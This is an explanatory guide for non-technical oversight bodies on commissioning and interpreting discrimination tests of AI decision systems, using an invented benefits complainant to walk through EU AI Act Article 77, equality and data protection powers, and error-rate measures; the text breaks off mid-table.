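# How non-technical oversight bodies can commission and interpret tests of AI systems

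## What is being asked when a rights complaint needs an AI system tested?

Public authorities and companies use AI systems to help decide whom to hire, whom to lend to, whom to stop at a border and whose benefit claim to check. A person who believes such a system has treated her unfairly can go to an ombudsman, an equality body, a human rights institution, a data protection authority, a tribunal or a court. Most of these bodies have lawyers and caseworkers but few or no engineers, and paperwork alone often cannot settle the complaint. Somebody then has to test the system by running it on chosen cases and measuring the results, or by measuring what it has done to real people. The oversight body has to decide what it wants to learn from the test and, afterwards, what the test has proved.

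Ms A, an invented complainant, belongs to an ethnic minority and receives a housing allowance from a national benefits agency. The agency has picked her claim for checking four times in three years. Each time she sent in her lease and bank statements, and twice an officer came to her home. The agency found nothing wrong in any of the checks. She learned from a letter that the agency uses a risk-scoring system, bought from a software company, to pick claims, which an officer then checks. Friends from her community tell similar stories. Her colleagues, nearly all from the majority population, have never had a check. She complains to the ombudsman that the system discriminates. The agency replies that the system does not use ethnic origin and that staff make every decision.

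In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model that picks claims for review in Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. The department, too, said staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

Ms A's complaint contains three questions. Did the agency wrong her? Does the system treat people from her minority worse than other people? If it does, is the difference unlawful? A tester can answer the second question but can only supply facts for the other two, which somebody else has to decide.

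Whether the agency wronged Ms A depends on her own file. A tester with access to the system can run her data again, see the score and find which entries raise it. This may reveal a simple error, such as an old debt that the agency recorded twice. It will not show whether the agency should have told her why it chose her, or whether a fourth check was reasonable after three clean ones. A gap between groups would not prove that she was affected by it, because her claim may have scored high for reasons that would have applied to anyone. An ombudsman can also find fault without comparing groups. In October 2026 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government had administered its aged-care assessment system unreasonably. One concern, as EconoTimes reported in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), was that assessors cannot change the automated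 result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate.

To find out whether Ms A's minority is treated worse, the tester compares counts for that minority with counts for a comparison group, and someone has to decide what "worse" means. Whether the difference is lawful is a separate question, because the law tolerates some differences. A test can measure the size of the gap, and perhaps whether the agency could have caught as many errors with a smaller one. Whether the agency's aim justifies the gap is a legal judgement.

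Even if Ms A's own scores turned out to have an innocent explanation, there could still be good reason to examine the system. *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024), which sets minimum standards for equality bodies, cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that discrimination can exist even where nobody has identified a victim.

### Who receives the complaint

Ombudsmen deal mainly with bad administration by public authorities, equality bodies with discrimination, and data protection authorities with the use of personal data. Human rights institutions have a broader remit. Courts and tribunals decide the disputes brought to them. One body can hold more than one of these roles. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) says in its *Submission to the Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules* that it is both Ireland's human rights institution and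 its equality body. In some other countries, the ombudsman is also the equality body.

For anyone planning a test, it matters more whether the body can bind the respondent, the organisation that the complaint is about. Some bodies can only advise. In October 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission to keep better records of how outside experts use AI when they evaluate projects for EU funds (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use*, 2026). Data protection authorities can impose fines. In April 2024 Greece's authority fined the country's migration ministry €175,000 over two surveillance and entry-control systems in facilities for asylum seekers (Shrishak and Pénicaud, *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination*, 2025). A court can strike a system down. South Africa's High Court held that the automated vetting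 behind a social relief grant was unconstitutional and invalid, although the government has appealed (Wits University, *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, 2026).

Some equality bodies in the EU issue non-binding opinions and others make binding decisions, because the directive lets each state choose. Courts can review binding decisions, so the tests behind them should be able to withstand challenge by a statistician the respondent hires. A test behind an opinion has to be good enough to persuade a respondent who is free to reject it, which can be difficult.

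Some bodies wait for a complaint, while others can open an inquiry on their own initiative. Under the directive, EU equality bodies should be able to do both. Shrishak and Pénicaud consider own-initiative inquiries especially important for AI, because people seldom know that a system has assessed them. Equinet, a network of 48 equality bodies, likewise notes that victims of discriminatory algorithms are often unaware of the discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used its own initiative to investigate possible systemic discrimination in the Dutch childcare benefits system. Such an inquiry has no individual complainant like Ms A and starts directly with the treatment of the group.

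Nearly all these bodies are short of engineers. In 2025 the campaign group ICCL surveyed the Irish authorities that were due to receive new powers under the EU AI Act. The Law Society of Ireland reported in *More resources needed for AI regulators* that none of the seven that replied had received any resources for the job. Kris Shrishak, who works for ICCL and co-wrote the guidelines above, told Irish Legal News that, to ICCL's understanding, only the data protection commission had the technical knowledge needed (*No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers*). This is a campaigner's assessment, and official figures will take a while. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1196* (2026) requires equality bodies to rate their resources for the "assessment of automated systems" on a scale from good to highly constrained, but states have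 until June 2031 to send in the first answers.

### What the system produces, and how to count its mistakes

An AI system takes in data and produces an output, usually a score, a ranking, a match or a piece of text. Ms A's system produces a score, a number meant to reflect how likely a claim is to contain an error. A ranking puts people in order, so that an agency can work down from the top until its staff run out of time. A face recognition system computes how similar two images are and declares a match if they are similar enough. A chatbot produces text, which is awkward to test because there is no single number to compare. Shrishak and Pénicaud recount that in 2024 a chatbot that New York City had put online gave out wrong information about labour law. To find a fault like that, someone who knows the law has to read the answers.

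A score has no effect until someone sets the decision threshold, the score above which the system acts. In Ms A's case, claims that score above it go to an officer and the rest do not. The choice of threshold often depends on staffing, and the agency can change it without changing the model. Test results obtained at one threshold may not hold at another. If the system ranks cases instead, the cut-off changes without anyone resetting it, because it depends on how many cases the staff can handle that month.

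Three measures describe what happens to the people on either side of the line, and an airport scanner can illustrate them. Suppose 1,000 passengers walk through the scanner, 100 carrying something forbidden and 900 not. The scanner stops 150 people, of whom 60 are carriers and 90 are innocent.

- The **flag rate** is the share of the whole group that the system singles out: 150 of 1,000, or 15%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of people who should not be flagged that the system flags anyway: 90 of the 900 innocent passengers, or 10%.
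- **Precision** is the share of flagged people whom the system was right to flag: 60 of 150, or 40%.

The last two are easy to confuse because both involve the same 90 innocent people. The false positive rate is those 90 as a share of all innocent passengers, while precision is the share of stopped passengers whom the scanner was right to stop. If the airport lowers the decision threshold, the scanner stops more passengers, including innocent ones, and precision usually falls.

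To test for discrimination, the tester calculates such a measure for each group and compares the results. The choice of measure depends on the complaint. If Ms A objects that officers check her community more often, the flag rate is the natural measure. If she objects that they keep checking people whose claims are correct, the relevant measure is the false positive rate. Lower precision for her minority would mean that the agency sends officers to people in that group on weaker grounds.

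The measures also require different records from the agency. A flag rate requires only a list of flagged claims and some way of knowing who belongs to which group. Precision also requires the outcomes of the checks. The false positive rate is the hardest to calculate because it depends on how many unflagged claims were correct, and the agency has never checked most of those.

A single figure for overall accuracy can hide errors that affect one group more than another. COMPAS, a system that courts in parts of the United States use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, does not take ethnic origin or skin colour as an input. Angwin and colleagues found in 2016 that its predictions of reoffending were correct 61% of the time, but that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend. *Strengthening legal protection against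 discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) uses the case to show how a system can have discriminatory effects without using the characteristic in question as an input.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, one of two kinds recognised in European law, means treating someone worse than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. In Finland, a finance company refused a customer online credit based on a scoring system that used data including gender, language, age and place of residence. The national non-discrimination tribunal held that this was direct discrimination on several grounds, as Xenidis (2025) reports in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*.

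Indirect discrimination happens when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. The respondent has a defence if the rule pursues a legitimate aim and the means are proportionate to that aim. Zuiderveen Borgesius considers this one of the weaknesses of the law when applied to algorithms, because the outcome depends so much on the circumstances of each case that nobody can be sure beforehand whether a rule is lawful.

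The agency's reply to Ms A, that the system does not use ethnic origin, at best answers a charge of direct discrimination. Other data can stand in for ethnic origin. A postcode can do so where a minority lives close together, and household size or a history of short leases might too. The Dutch agency that pays student grants used a risk profile to choose students for fraud checks. It later acknowledged that students with a non-European migration background had received higher risk scores and that staff had more often selected them for home visits. Xenidis classes this as indirect discrimination. The Dutch case also weakens the other defence the agency gave Ms A, because the difference was still there even though staff selected the students by hand.

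The legal category affects what the tester should look for. For direct discrimination, the tester checks whether changing only the characteristic changes the outcome. Testing for indirect discrimination means comparing the groups' actual outcomes, whatever the inputs were.

### Reading the documents and testing the system

Before anyone runs a test, the ombudsman can ask for the technical description, the list of inputs, the contract with the software company, and the agency's own risk assessment. These documents establish what people wrote about the system, but it takes a test to establish what the system does. Sometimes the documents are enough, and a list of inputs that includes gender, as in the Finnish case, is strong evidence by itself.

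Documents about an AI system are often not enough to settle a rights complaint. An Austrian telecoms company refused a woman a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Xenidis notes that the information she received about her score nevertheless showed very good credit standing. In France, civil-society groups filed a freedom of information request about the risk scoring of family benefit claimants. They received the source code of earlier models but not the current one, and partly redacted lists of variables. Even accurate documents can leave out the figure that matters. Shrishak and Pénicaud give the example of a welfare system that performs well for Black people overall but badly for Black women, which a document reporting only the overall result would not reveal.

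Under Article 77 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, certain authorities that protect fundamental rights can request the documentation of a high-risk system. If the documentation is insufficient, they can ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally, to organise a test.

The oversight body still needs the documents even if it commissions a test. Without them, the tester may not know which version of the system scored Ms A or what the decision threshold was at the time. A test also can't show why the agency wanted the system or whether it considered a less intrusive alternative, which are central questions in any argument about justification.

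### What each party knows

Ms A can provide information that is not in any database: what the officers asked, how the checks affected her, and whether something in her life changed shortly before they began. She does not know her score, and she cannot see how the system treats thousands of other people. Her friends' stories are a reason to investigate, but they are not a reliable measure of how common checks are, because people who have had a check talk about it more than people who have not.

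The agency, as respondent, holds the records of who was flagged, at what decision threshold, and what the officers found. It also knows why it wanted the system. But it may know less than Ms A supposes. If it has never compared groups, it may be as unaware of the disparity as she is, a possibility that Zuiderveen Borgesius raises. The software company may be the only party that understands how the model produces a score.

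Questions must be worded carefully to find out what the respondent does know. In October 2026 a British MP, Ben Spencer, asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation, what proportion the department had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. The answer did not cover software that selects claims for a review of their accuracy. Four weeks later, the department was reported to be testing an AI model for that use.

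The ombudsman knows the law, and therefore which groups and kinds of disadvantage count. The office may also hold other complaints about the same agency, if staff can find them. Unia, the Belgian equality body, has admitted that its staff easily overlook the field for recording that a complaint involves AI because it is so deep in the forms. But the ombudsman usually cannot tell whether a figure in a technical report is sound.

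The tester can tell that, and can also say early on whether the agency's data are good enough to support any answer, but does not know which difference matters legally. An engineer asked only whether the system is "biased" will choose a definition, and even a reasonable one may have little to do with Ms A's complaint.

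## What legal powers let these bodies obtain a test?

An ombudsman can usually make a public agency hand over its files. Making somebody run the agency's risk-scoring system and measure the results is harder, because most investigative powers cover only information that already exists. If the benefits agency has never compared how often it checks people from Ms A's minority with how often it checks everyone else, the ombudsman has no document to demand.

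Article 77 of the EU AI Act was written for this situation, but it has applied only since 2 August 2026 and may be of little use for years for a system like the one that scored Ms A. In the meantime, a body that wants a test will mostly have to rely on equality law, data protection law or the courts.

### Article 77 step by step

National authorities that supervise or enforce EU law protecting fundamental rights can use Article 77. Each government had to publish a list of these authorities by 2 November 2024. Ireland named nine, according to Mittelstadt's (2024) handbook for equality bodies, *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*. Italy missed the deadline, according to Paolucci's *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act*. Governments may also disagree about which bodies belong on the list. In *Article 77. Powers of Authorities Protecting Fundamental Rights*,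 a legal commentary on the original text, Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025) write that the wording could be read to cover only bodies established under EU law, or any body that protects a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They think the broader reading fits the Act's purpose better. An ombudsman with a general mandate might therefore be listed in one country but not in another.

If Ms A's ombudsman is on the list, its first step is to ask the market surveillance authority for documents that the ombudsman needs to do its job. The most useful are likely to be the technical documentation, which a provider must write before it puts a high-risk system on the market, and the logs that the system records automatically. Mittelstadt expects technical standards, which European standards organisations are still writing, to determine how much detail the documentation contains. If the standards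 do not require error rates for each ethnic group, a provider may not have calculated them.

The ombudsman then has to decide whether the documents are enough to establish an infringement of fundamental rights law. A system can meet every technical requirement of the AI Act and still need a test, because the ombudsman is looking for a breach of fundamental rights law. In Ms A's case, the ombudsman could easily explain why the documents were insufficient if they gave the system's overall accuracy but no flag rates by ethnic origin. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler read the order of the steps strictly and hold that a body can request a test only after it has seen the documents and found them insufficient.

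The ombudsman can then make a "reasoned request" for a test. The Act prescribes no form for it, but a sensible request would list the documents received, identify the questions they leave unanswered and explain how a test could answer them. If the conditions are met, the market surveillance authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and "with the close involvement" of the ombudsman. The ombudsman doesn't need its own laboratory, and Article 84 also requires the EU to set up testing support structures.

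### What Article 77 leaves open

The article has no rule on who pays for the test. The market surveillance authority organises it, so the authority will presumably have to pay first. EU product law allows member states to let their authorities recover testing costs from a company, but only if the product is found to break the rules. An authority with a small budget therefore takes a financial risk each time it agrees to a test, because it cannot recover the cost if the system passes.

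Article 77 also leaves the choice of method open, describing testing only as "through technical means". Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler point out that the Act regulates testing in real-world conditions elsewhere, and that Article 77 does not refer to those rules. They infer that a rights body may be able to request any kind of test. But the power to request a kind of test is weaker than the power to choose it, and "close involvement" could mean anything from approving the design to attending a few meetings. An ombudsman would benefit from agreeing its role in writing before work begins, especially its say over which groups the tester compares.

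There is not even an approximate figure for "reasonable time". The nearest comparison is the four-month limit that applies when a national authority asks the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises some AI systems, to act against a company. Within that time, the AI Office only has to say whether it will act. A test could easily take longer, and the agency may replace the system in the meantime. The ombudsman should therefore ask the agency at the outset to keep the version that scored Ms A and its settings and records.

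Article 77 offers no appeal if the market surveillance authority refuses a request. The authority might refuse on the grounds that the documents are sufficient, that the request lacks reasons or that the system is not high-risk. The ombudsman can point to the word "shall" in the testing paragraph and to the duty of public authorities to cooperate in good faith when they apply EU law, a duty that Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler consider binding here. If that fails, the ombudsman would have to go to the national administrative courts, if national law lets one public body sue another. Obstruction by the provider is easier to deal with, because the market surveillance authority has its own investigative powers and the Act provides for fines.

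### What changed in July 2026

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, rewrote the first part of Article 77. Previously, a rights body could ask a provider or deployer for documents directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority of the request. The body now sends its request to the authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer "where necessary and without undue delay".

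The new first paragraph refers clumsily to documentation "created or maintained from the relevant market surveillance authority", which a reluctant official might take to mean only documents the authority already has. The next paragraph of the adopted text rules out that reading by requiring the authority to obtain what it does not have. The version in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has the same wording.

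The amendment also lets rights bodies request "information" as well as documents, and obtain it in machine-readable form, which can save a tester from retyping tables. A new paragraph obliges rights bodies and market surveillance authorities to assist each other and exchange information. Going through a market surveillance authority may make the answers more reliable, because a company that gives the authority false or incomplete information risks a fine. But the rights body then depends on an office that may have other priorities.

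The right to documents also covers more systems than before. It used to apply only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, but the new text drops that limit. The testing paragraph has not changed, so a rights body can still request a test only of "the high-risk AI system", according to the comparison of old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*. A body may therefore obtain documents about a system that it has no right to have tested.

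This could matter to Ms A because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The agency could argue that its software only chooses which files an officer opens. The ombudsman could reply that this choice is the first step towards reducing or reclaiming a benefit. Neither argument is obviously wrong. A provider that concludes a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk must document why, and the market surveillance authority can ask to see that assessment.

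When a system's provider also built the general-purpose AI model underneath, the AI Office in Brussels alone supervises the system, in place of the market surveillance authority. There are some exceptions, such as systems provided by law enforcement authorities. A rights body would presumably send its Article 77 request to the AI Office, although the amended text does not set out how. An employer that only uses such a system remains under national supervision, so a complaint about one recruitment tool could involve two supervisors.

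The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. Article 77 began to apply six days later, so the original right to go straight to the provider never took effect. Guides written before then, including Mittelstadt's, describe the old procedure. The European Commission's *Article 77* page has also carried the original wording, under a notice that it is out of date.

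The preamble to the EU AI Act states that bodies with existing powers under other laws to request information directly from operators keep those powers. A body can cite this passage if a respondent insists that all questions must now go through the market surveillance authority.

### Why there may be no documents before December 2027

The same regulation postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reasons given in the preamble are late technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities.

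Article 77 was not postponed, but the duties to write technical documentation, keep logs and assess the effects on fundamental rights were. An ombudsman that requests these documents today may therefore learn that they do not exist. It could argue, with some logic, that missing documents are insufficient documents and go straight to a test. However, the rules that define which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so a provider can answer that no system yet meets the condition for a test.

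A system that is on the market before the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption depends on when the first copy of that type and model went on the market, so an employer could buy an exempt system in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Ms A's agency has used its system for at least three years, so unless the system is significantly redesigned, it may not have to comply until then. The exemption is worded so broadly that a provider might also argue that Article 77 does not apply to its older system until that date.

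The ombudsman's own statutory powers are currently the better way to get documents. These powers can cover the agency's instructions to staff, its records of past checks and the impact assessment that data protection law often requires.

No request for a test under Article 77 had become public by early December 2026. One may have been made in confidence, since Article 78 restricts what the authorities may disclose, but the dates make this unlikely. In April 2026, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2026) was still preparing a meeting with Article 77 bodies to discuss the difficulties of oversight. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but these went to providers of general-purpose AI models and were unrelated to Article 77.

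Rights bodies may also fail to use the power because nobody tells them about a problem. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler note that providers must report risks to the market surveillance authority but have no duty to report them to rights bodies. The authority must, however, pass on to rights bodies any reports of serious incidents that involve a breach of fundamental rights. Anyone who believes someone has broken the AI Act can also complain to the authority under Article 85 without giving up any other remedy.

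### When an authority can see the source code

Article 74(13) of the AI Act gives only market surveillance authorities access to a system's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, so an equality body or ombudsman cannot use this power. The authority must make a reasoned request and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

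The first condition makes it harder to get access to the code over a discrimination complaint. The authority has to connect its suspicion to one of the Act's own requirements, such as the duty to examine training data for bias. Suspecting that the agency has broken equality law is not enough. Those requirements do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, so a provider could plausibly resist any such request before then.

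The July amendment left Article 74 unchanged but specified how the AI Office may use the same power. The office can make a "simple request", which the company can decline, or issue a formal decision, which is binding but can be challenged before the EU's Court of Justice. The neighbouring paragraph, 74(12), will often be more useful to a tester because it gives market surveillance authorities access to the data used to develop a system and allows remote access through a technical interface.

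### Equality bodies' own investigations

Two EU directives of May 2024 give equality bodies some investigative powers, so the statement in Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler's commentary that EU law gave them none is no longer correct. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to put the directives into national law. Directive 2024/1499 covers, among other grounds, racial and ethnic origin, and Directive 2024/1500 covers equal treatment of women and men at work.

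Under both, an equality body needs only to consider that discrimination may have occurred before it opens an inquiry. The state must give it effective rights to the information needed to establish whether there was discrimination. The low threshold for opening an inquiry does not depend on the AI Act, so it applies whether or not the system is high-risk or counts as AI, and regardless of when the provider put it on the market.

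The directives do not mention tests, however. A right of access to information certainly covers a list of flagged claims, and the equality body can have its own expert calculate flag rates from that list. National law determines whether the right also covers an order to run the system on new cases. States may give the fact-finding to a different body, provided the equality body receives the results on request. They also decide what happens to a respondent that does not answer. Sweden's Equality Ombudsman could already demand information about situations involving AI, and can back a demand with a financial penalty. In other countries, an equality body may have little more than a right to ask. Where a country has missed the deadline, its courts must still interpret existing statutes in line with the directives as far as they can.

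### Data protection authorities

A data protection authority has stronger powers than most equality bodies. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, it can order an organisation to supply any information it needs, carry out an audit, and obtain access to premises, data-processing equipment and all relevant personal data. An organisation that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although states may exempt their own public authorities from fines. An auditor with access to the equipment and the data can run a test, although Article 58 does not use that word.

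The authority may use these powers only to enforce data protection law, and a difference in flag rates does not in itself breach that law. To act on such a difference, the authority usually relies on the rule that organisations must process personal data lawfully and fairly. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of childcare benefits. It found, among other things, that the administration had used applicants' nationality as an indicator in a system that automatically marked some applications as risky.

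Ms A's ombudsman could therefore propose a joint investigation, or advise her to complain to the data protection authority as well. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler note that for AI used in law enforcement, migration and the courts, the data protection authority may also be the market surveillance authority. It would then hold both sets of powers and could organise a test without having to persuade anybody else.

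### Courts and court-appointed experts

Judges often have the widest powers, but somebody has to bring a case first. In many countries a court can order a party to disclose documents and can appoint an expert who answers to the judge. In Germany the court directs the expert's work and can set the questions. A French civil judge can order an expert examination before a lawsuit begins, if the applicant has a legitimate reason to secure evidence. In United States federal courts, the rules allow one party to "test, or sample" the other's electronically stored information. The expense can deter parties, since a court may require the one that wants the expert to advance the fee.

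Trade secrets do not automatically defeat such an order. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Austrian woman who could not get a €10 phone contract was entitled to an explanation of how the credit company had actually used her data to reach the result. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the complainant may see.

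The 2024 directives also require states to give equality bodies a role in court proceedings, though each state can choose whether the bodies bring cases in their own name, act for victims or support them.

### Ombudsmen and commissions outside the EU

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can investigate a federal agency after a complaint or on its own initiative. It can demand information and documents, question people under oath and enter the agency's premises. It cannot order the agency to change a decision, and its statute gives it no express power to commission a test that the agency must submit to. It can recommend a test and, if the agency refuses, publish that refusal.

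Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate a named organisation only if it suspects an unlawful act. It can then require the organisation to supply information and documents that the organisation already has, and can ask a court to enforce the demand. It cannot use this power to obtain the results of a test that nobody has run. If the commission thinks an organisation has broken the law, it can also offer an agreement in which the organisation promises to take certain steps, which could include testing the system.

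The UK's data protection regulator has a power much closer to what an oversight body would want. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it can require an organisation to have an approved expert write a report on a matter the regulator specifies. The organisation proposes the expert and pays, but the regulator can reject the proposal and approve somebody else. Article 77 leaves open both who pays and who chooses the tester.

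### The powers compared

The quickest way for Ms A's ombudsman to get a test in late 2026 is probably to use its own statute to obtain the records of past checks, have an expert compare the groups, and ask the agency to agree to any further testing. If the agency refuses, the data protection authority is the most promising ally.

| Body | Power | What triggers it | Can it compel a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
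| Article 77 body (EU) | Documents through the market surveillance authority, then a request for a test | Need for the documents under its mandate, then a finding that they are insufficient | Indirectly, and only for high-risk systems. The market surveillance authority must organise the test. |
| Market surveillance authority (EU) | Documents, data, testing and, under two conditions, source code | Its own checks, a complaint or an Article 77 request | Yes, but most high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
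| Equality body (EU) | Inquiry with access to information | Signs of possible discrimination, with or without a complaint | Not under the directives. National law may go further. |
| Data protection authority (EU) | Information orders, audits, access to data and equipment | A possible breach of data protection law | In effect yes, as part of an audit |
| Court | Disclosure orders and court-appointed experts | A lawsuit, or in some countries a legitimate reason to secure evidence before one | Often, depending on national procedure |
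| Commonwealth Ombudsman (Australia) | Information, documents, questioning under oath, entry to premises | A complaint or its own initiative | No, it can only recommend one |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (Britain) | Existing information and documents | Suspicion of an unlawful act | No, but it can negotiate one |
| Data protection regulator (UK) | Report by an approved expert at the organisation's expense | A check on compliance with data protection law | Yes, through the expert's report |

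## Who turns a complaint into a test question, and how?

Ms A complains that the agency's system discriminates. An engineer who received only that sentence would almost have to agree, because "bias" has a neutral technical meaning. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report that European AI standards writers are taking into account, defines it as a "systematic difference in treatment" of people, groups or objects. The agency bought its system to treat some claims differently from others. Mittelstadt writes that a system that classifies cases or predicts outcomes cannot work without bias in this neutral sense.

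The ombudsman needs a narrower question that can be answered by counting. Writing it requires a caseworker who has listened to Ms A, a lawyer who knows which differences matter, and an engineer who knows what the agency's records can show. These three people may use the same words for different things. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) traces misunderstandings between lawyers and computer scientists to the unclear overlap between algorithmic bias and legal discrimination. The office should therefore settle early who makes the final decision on each point.

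### What the caseworker does first

In September 2026 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, published guidance for this stage, the *European assessment methodology on algorithmic discrimination*. Louise Hooper, Ylja Remmits and Ioanna Papageorgiou wrote it mainly for equality bodies. Remmits had led projects at Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that helps governments assess their systems, according to the Council of Europe's profile page *Ylja Remmits*. Caseworkers and experts had tried out a draft at a seminar in Brussels in April, according to the Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* (2026).

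The Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026) sets out a methodology with four main steps. The caseworker identifies the systems involved in the case, gathers the information needed to spot possible discrimination, assesses it legally and technically, and looks for remedies if there was discrimination.

The first step is easy in Ms A's case because the agency's letter mentions the system. Many complainants have no such letter, so the caseworker has to ask the respondent whether software scored, ranked or sorted the case. In the second step, the caseworker would request the list of inputs, the decision threshold and the records of past checks. If these documents contain no flag rates by ethnic origin, the office discovers in the third step that it needs a test.

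It helps to consider possible remedies before the test, even though they come last. If the ombudsman might recommend a higher decision threshold, the tester should also calculate what would have happened at a higher one. Adding that calculation later could mean negotiating access to the system again.

The equality bodies of Belgium, Finland and Portugal worked on the methodology with the Council of Europe for two years. It is available in English, French, Dutch, Finnish, Portuguese and Swedish, according to the Council of Europe's project page, *Upholding equality and non-discrimination by Equality bodies*.

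### Seven choices between the complaint and the test

Once the caseworker has found the system and collected the documents, the office must make seven choices. Both Ms A and the agency should see the draft test question and comment on it before the ombudsman decides. Both sides in England's Post Office Horizon trial similarly worked from one list of issues.

| Choice | What it settles | Kind of choice | Who signs it off |
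|---|---|---|---|
| Legal wrong | Which rule the respondent may have broken | Legal | The oversight body's lawyer |
| Decision point | Which act in the process to measure | Shared | The lawyer, after the respondent has confirmed in writing how the process works |
| Comparison group | Whose treatment to set beside that of the complainant's group | Legal, once the tester has said what the data allow | The lawyer |
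| Outcome | Which measure to compare | Legal, once the tester has explained the measures | The person who will decide the complaint |
| People and period | Whose cases to count, and between which dates | Shared | The lawyer and the tester together |
| System version | Which model and settings to test | Technical | The respondent certifies it and the tester verifies it |
| Decision rule | Which result would count for or against the complaint | Legal, with a statistician's advice | The person who will decide the complaint, before any results arrive |

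Ms A's word "discriminates" could mean direct or indirect discrimination, and each needs a different test. Her file also contains a complaint about bad administration, because she was checked a fourth time after three clean checks. The lawyer should write a separate question for each wrong the ombudsman intends to pursue. Since the agency denies using ethnic origin, indirect discrimination is the natural place to start.

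To find the decision point, somebody has to map the whole process. *Algorithmic bias risk management* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025), a methodology for Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, asks the owner of a system to write down what event starts it, what data go in and why, and what comes out. The owner must also say whether staff simply confirm the machine's recommendation or weigh it up, or whether the machine acts alone. The methodology is for organisations that run AI systems, but an ombudsman can send the same questions to a respondent.

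The agency might answer that the system scores every claim once a month and that claims above the decision threshold go to an officer, who asks for documents, may visit the claimant's home, and may reduce the allowance. The agency's statement that staff make every decision is true of the visits and reductions, but the system alone determines whose claim reaches an officer. Ms A complains about being picked, so the test should measure who lands above the decision threshold. Home visits need a separate count among people already picked, because officers choose whom to visit. A tester who didn't identify which decision the complaint is about might well measure reductions in the allowance, which Ms A has never had.

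Ms A compares herself with colleagues who have never had a check. Some of them may never have claimed the allowance, so the system would never have scored them. A fair comparison includes only people the system could have picked. The lawyer must also decide whether to compare Ms A's minority with the majority population or with all other claimants. Suppose the system picks members of a second minority just as often as members of hers. Adding them to the comparison group would raise the share of that group picked and shrink the gap, although the agency would be treating Ms A the same as before.

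The tester informs this choice by reporting what can be tested with the available data. For example, a benefits agency may know claimants' country of birth but not their ethnic origin. The lawyer then has to decide whether country of birth is an acceptable stand-in, even though it misses members of the minority who were born in the agency's country.

Three years of records would cover all of Ms A's checks, but the question must also say what to count. A hundred flags could mean a hundred people flagged once or 25 people flagged four times. Since Ms A objects to the repetition, the tester should count both flags and people flagged more than once. If the agency also picks some claims at random, the tester should count those separately, because they weren't picked using the score.

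Bogdanov and colleagues suggest recording the system version as a version number or the identifier under which the developers stored the code. The agency may have changed the model or the decision threshold between Ms A's first check and her fourth, so it should certify which model and threshold it was using on each date. The tester can check this by entering her data as they stood on one of those dates. If the new score differs from the one in the log, the agency has probably supplied the wrong version or the wrong data.

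The same seven choices apply to complaints that are not about discrimination, although some of the answers differ. For the New York City chatbot that gave wrong information about labour law, the legal wrong would be misinformation by a public authority, and the outcome would be the share of answers that a labour lawyer marks as wrong. There would be no comparison group of people, but the ombudsman might want to know how often the city's own staff answer the same questions wrongly.

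### The benefit checks by four measures

The choice of outcome is the hardest to explain without numbers. Suppose 400 people from Ms A's minority (Group A) and 900 from the majority population (Group B) receive the allowance in her district. As a trial, officers check all 1,300 claims without seeing the scores. They find a real irregularity, meaning an overpayment caused by wrong or missing information, in 100 claims. The tester then compares these findings with the system's flags.

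| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 400 | 900 |
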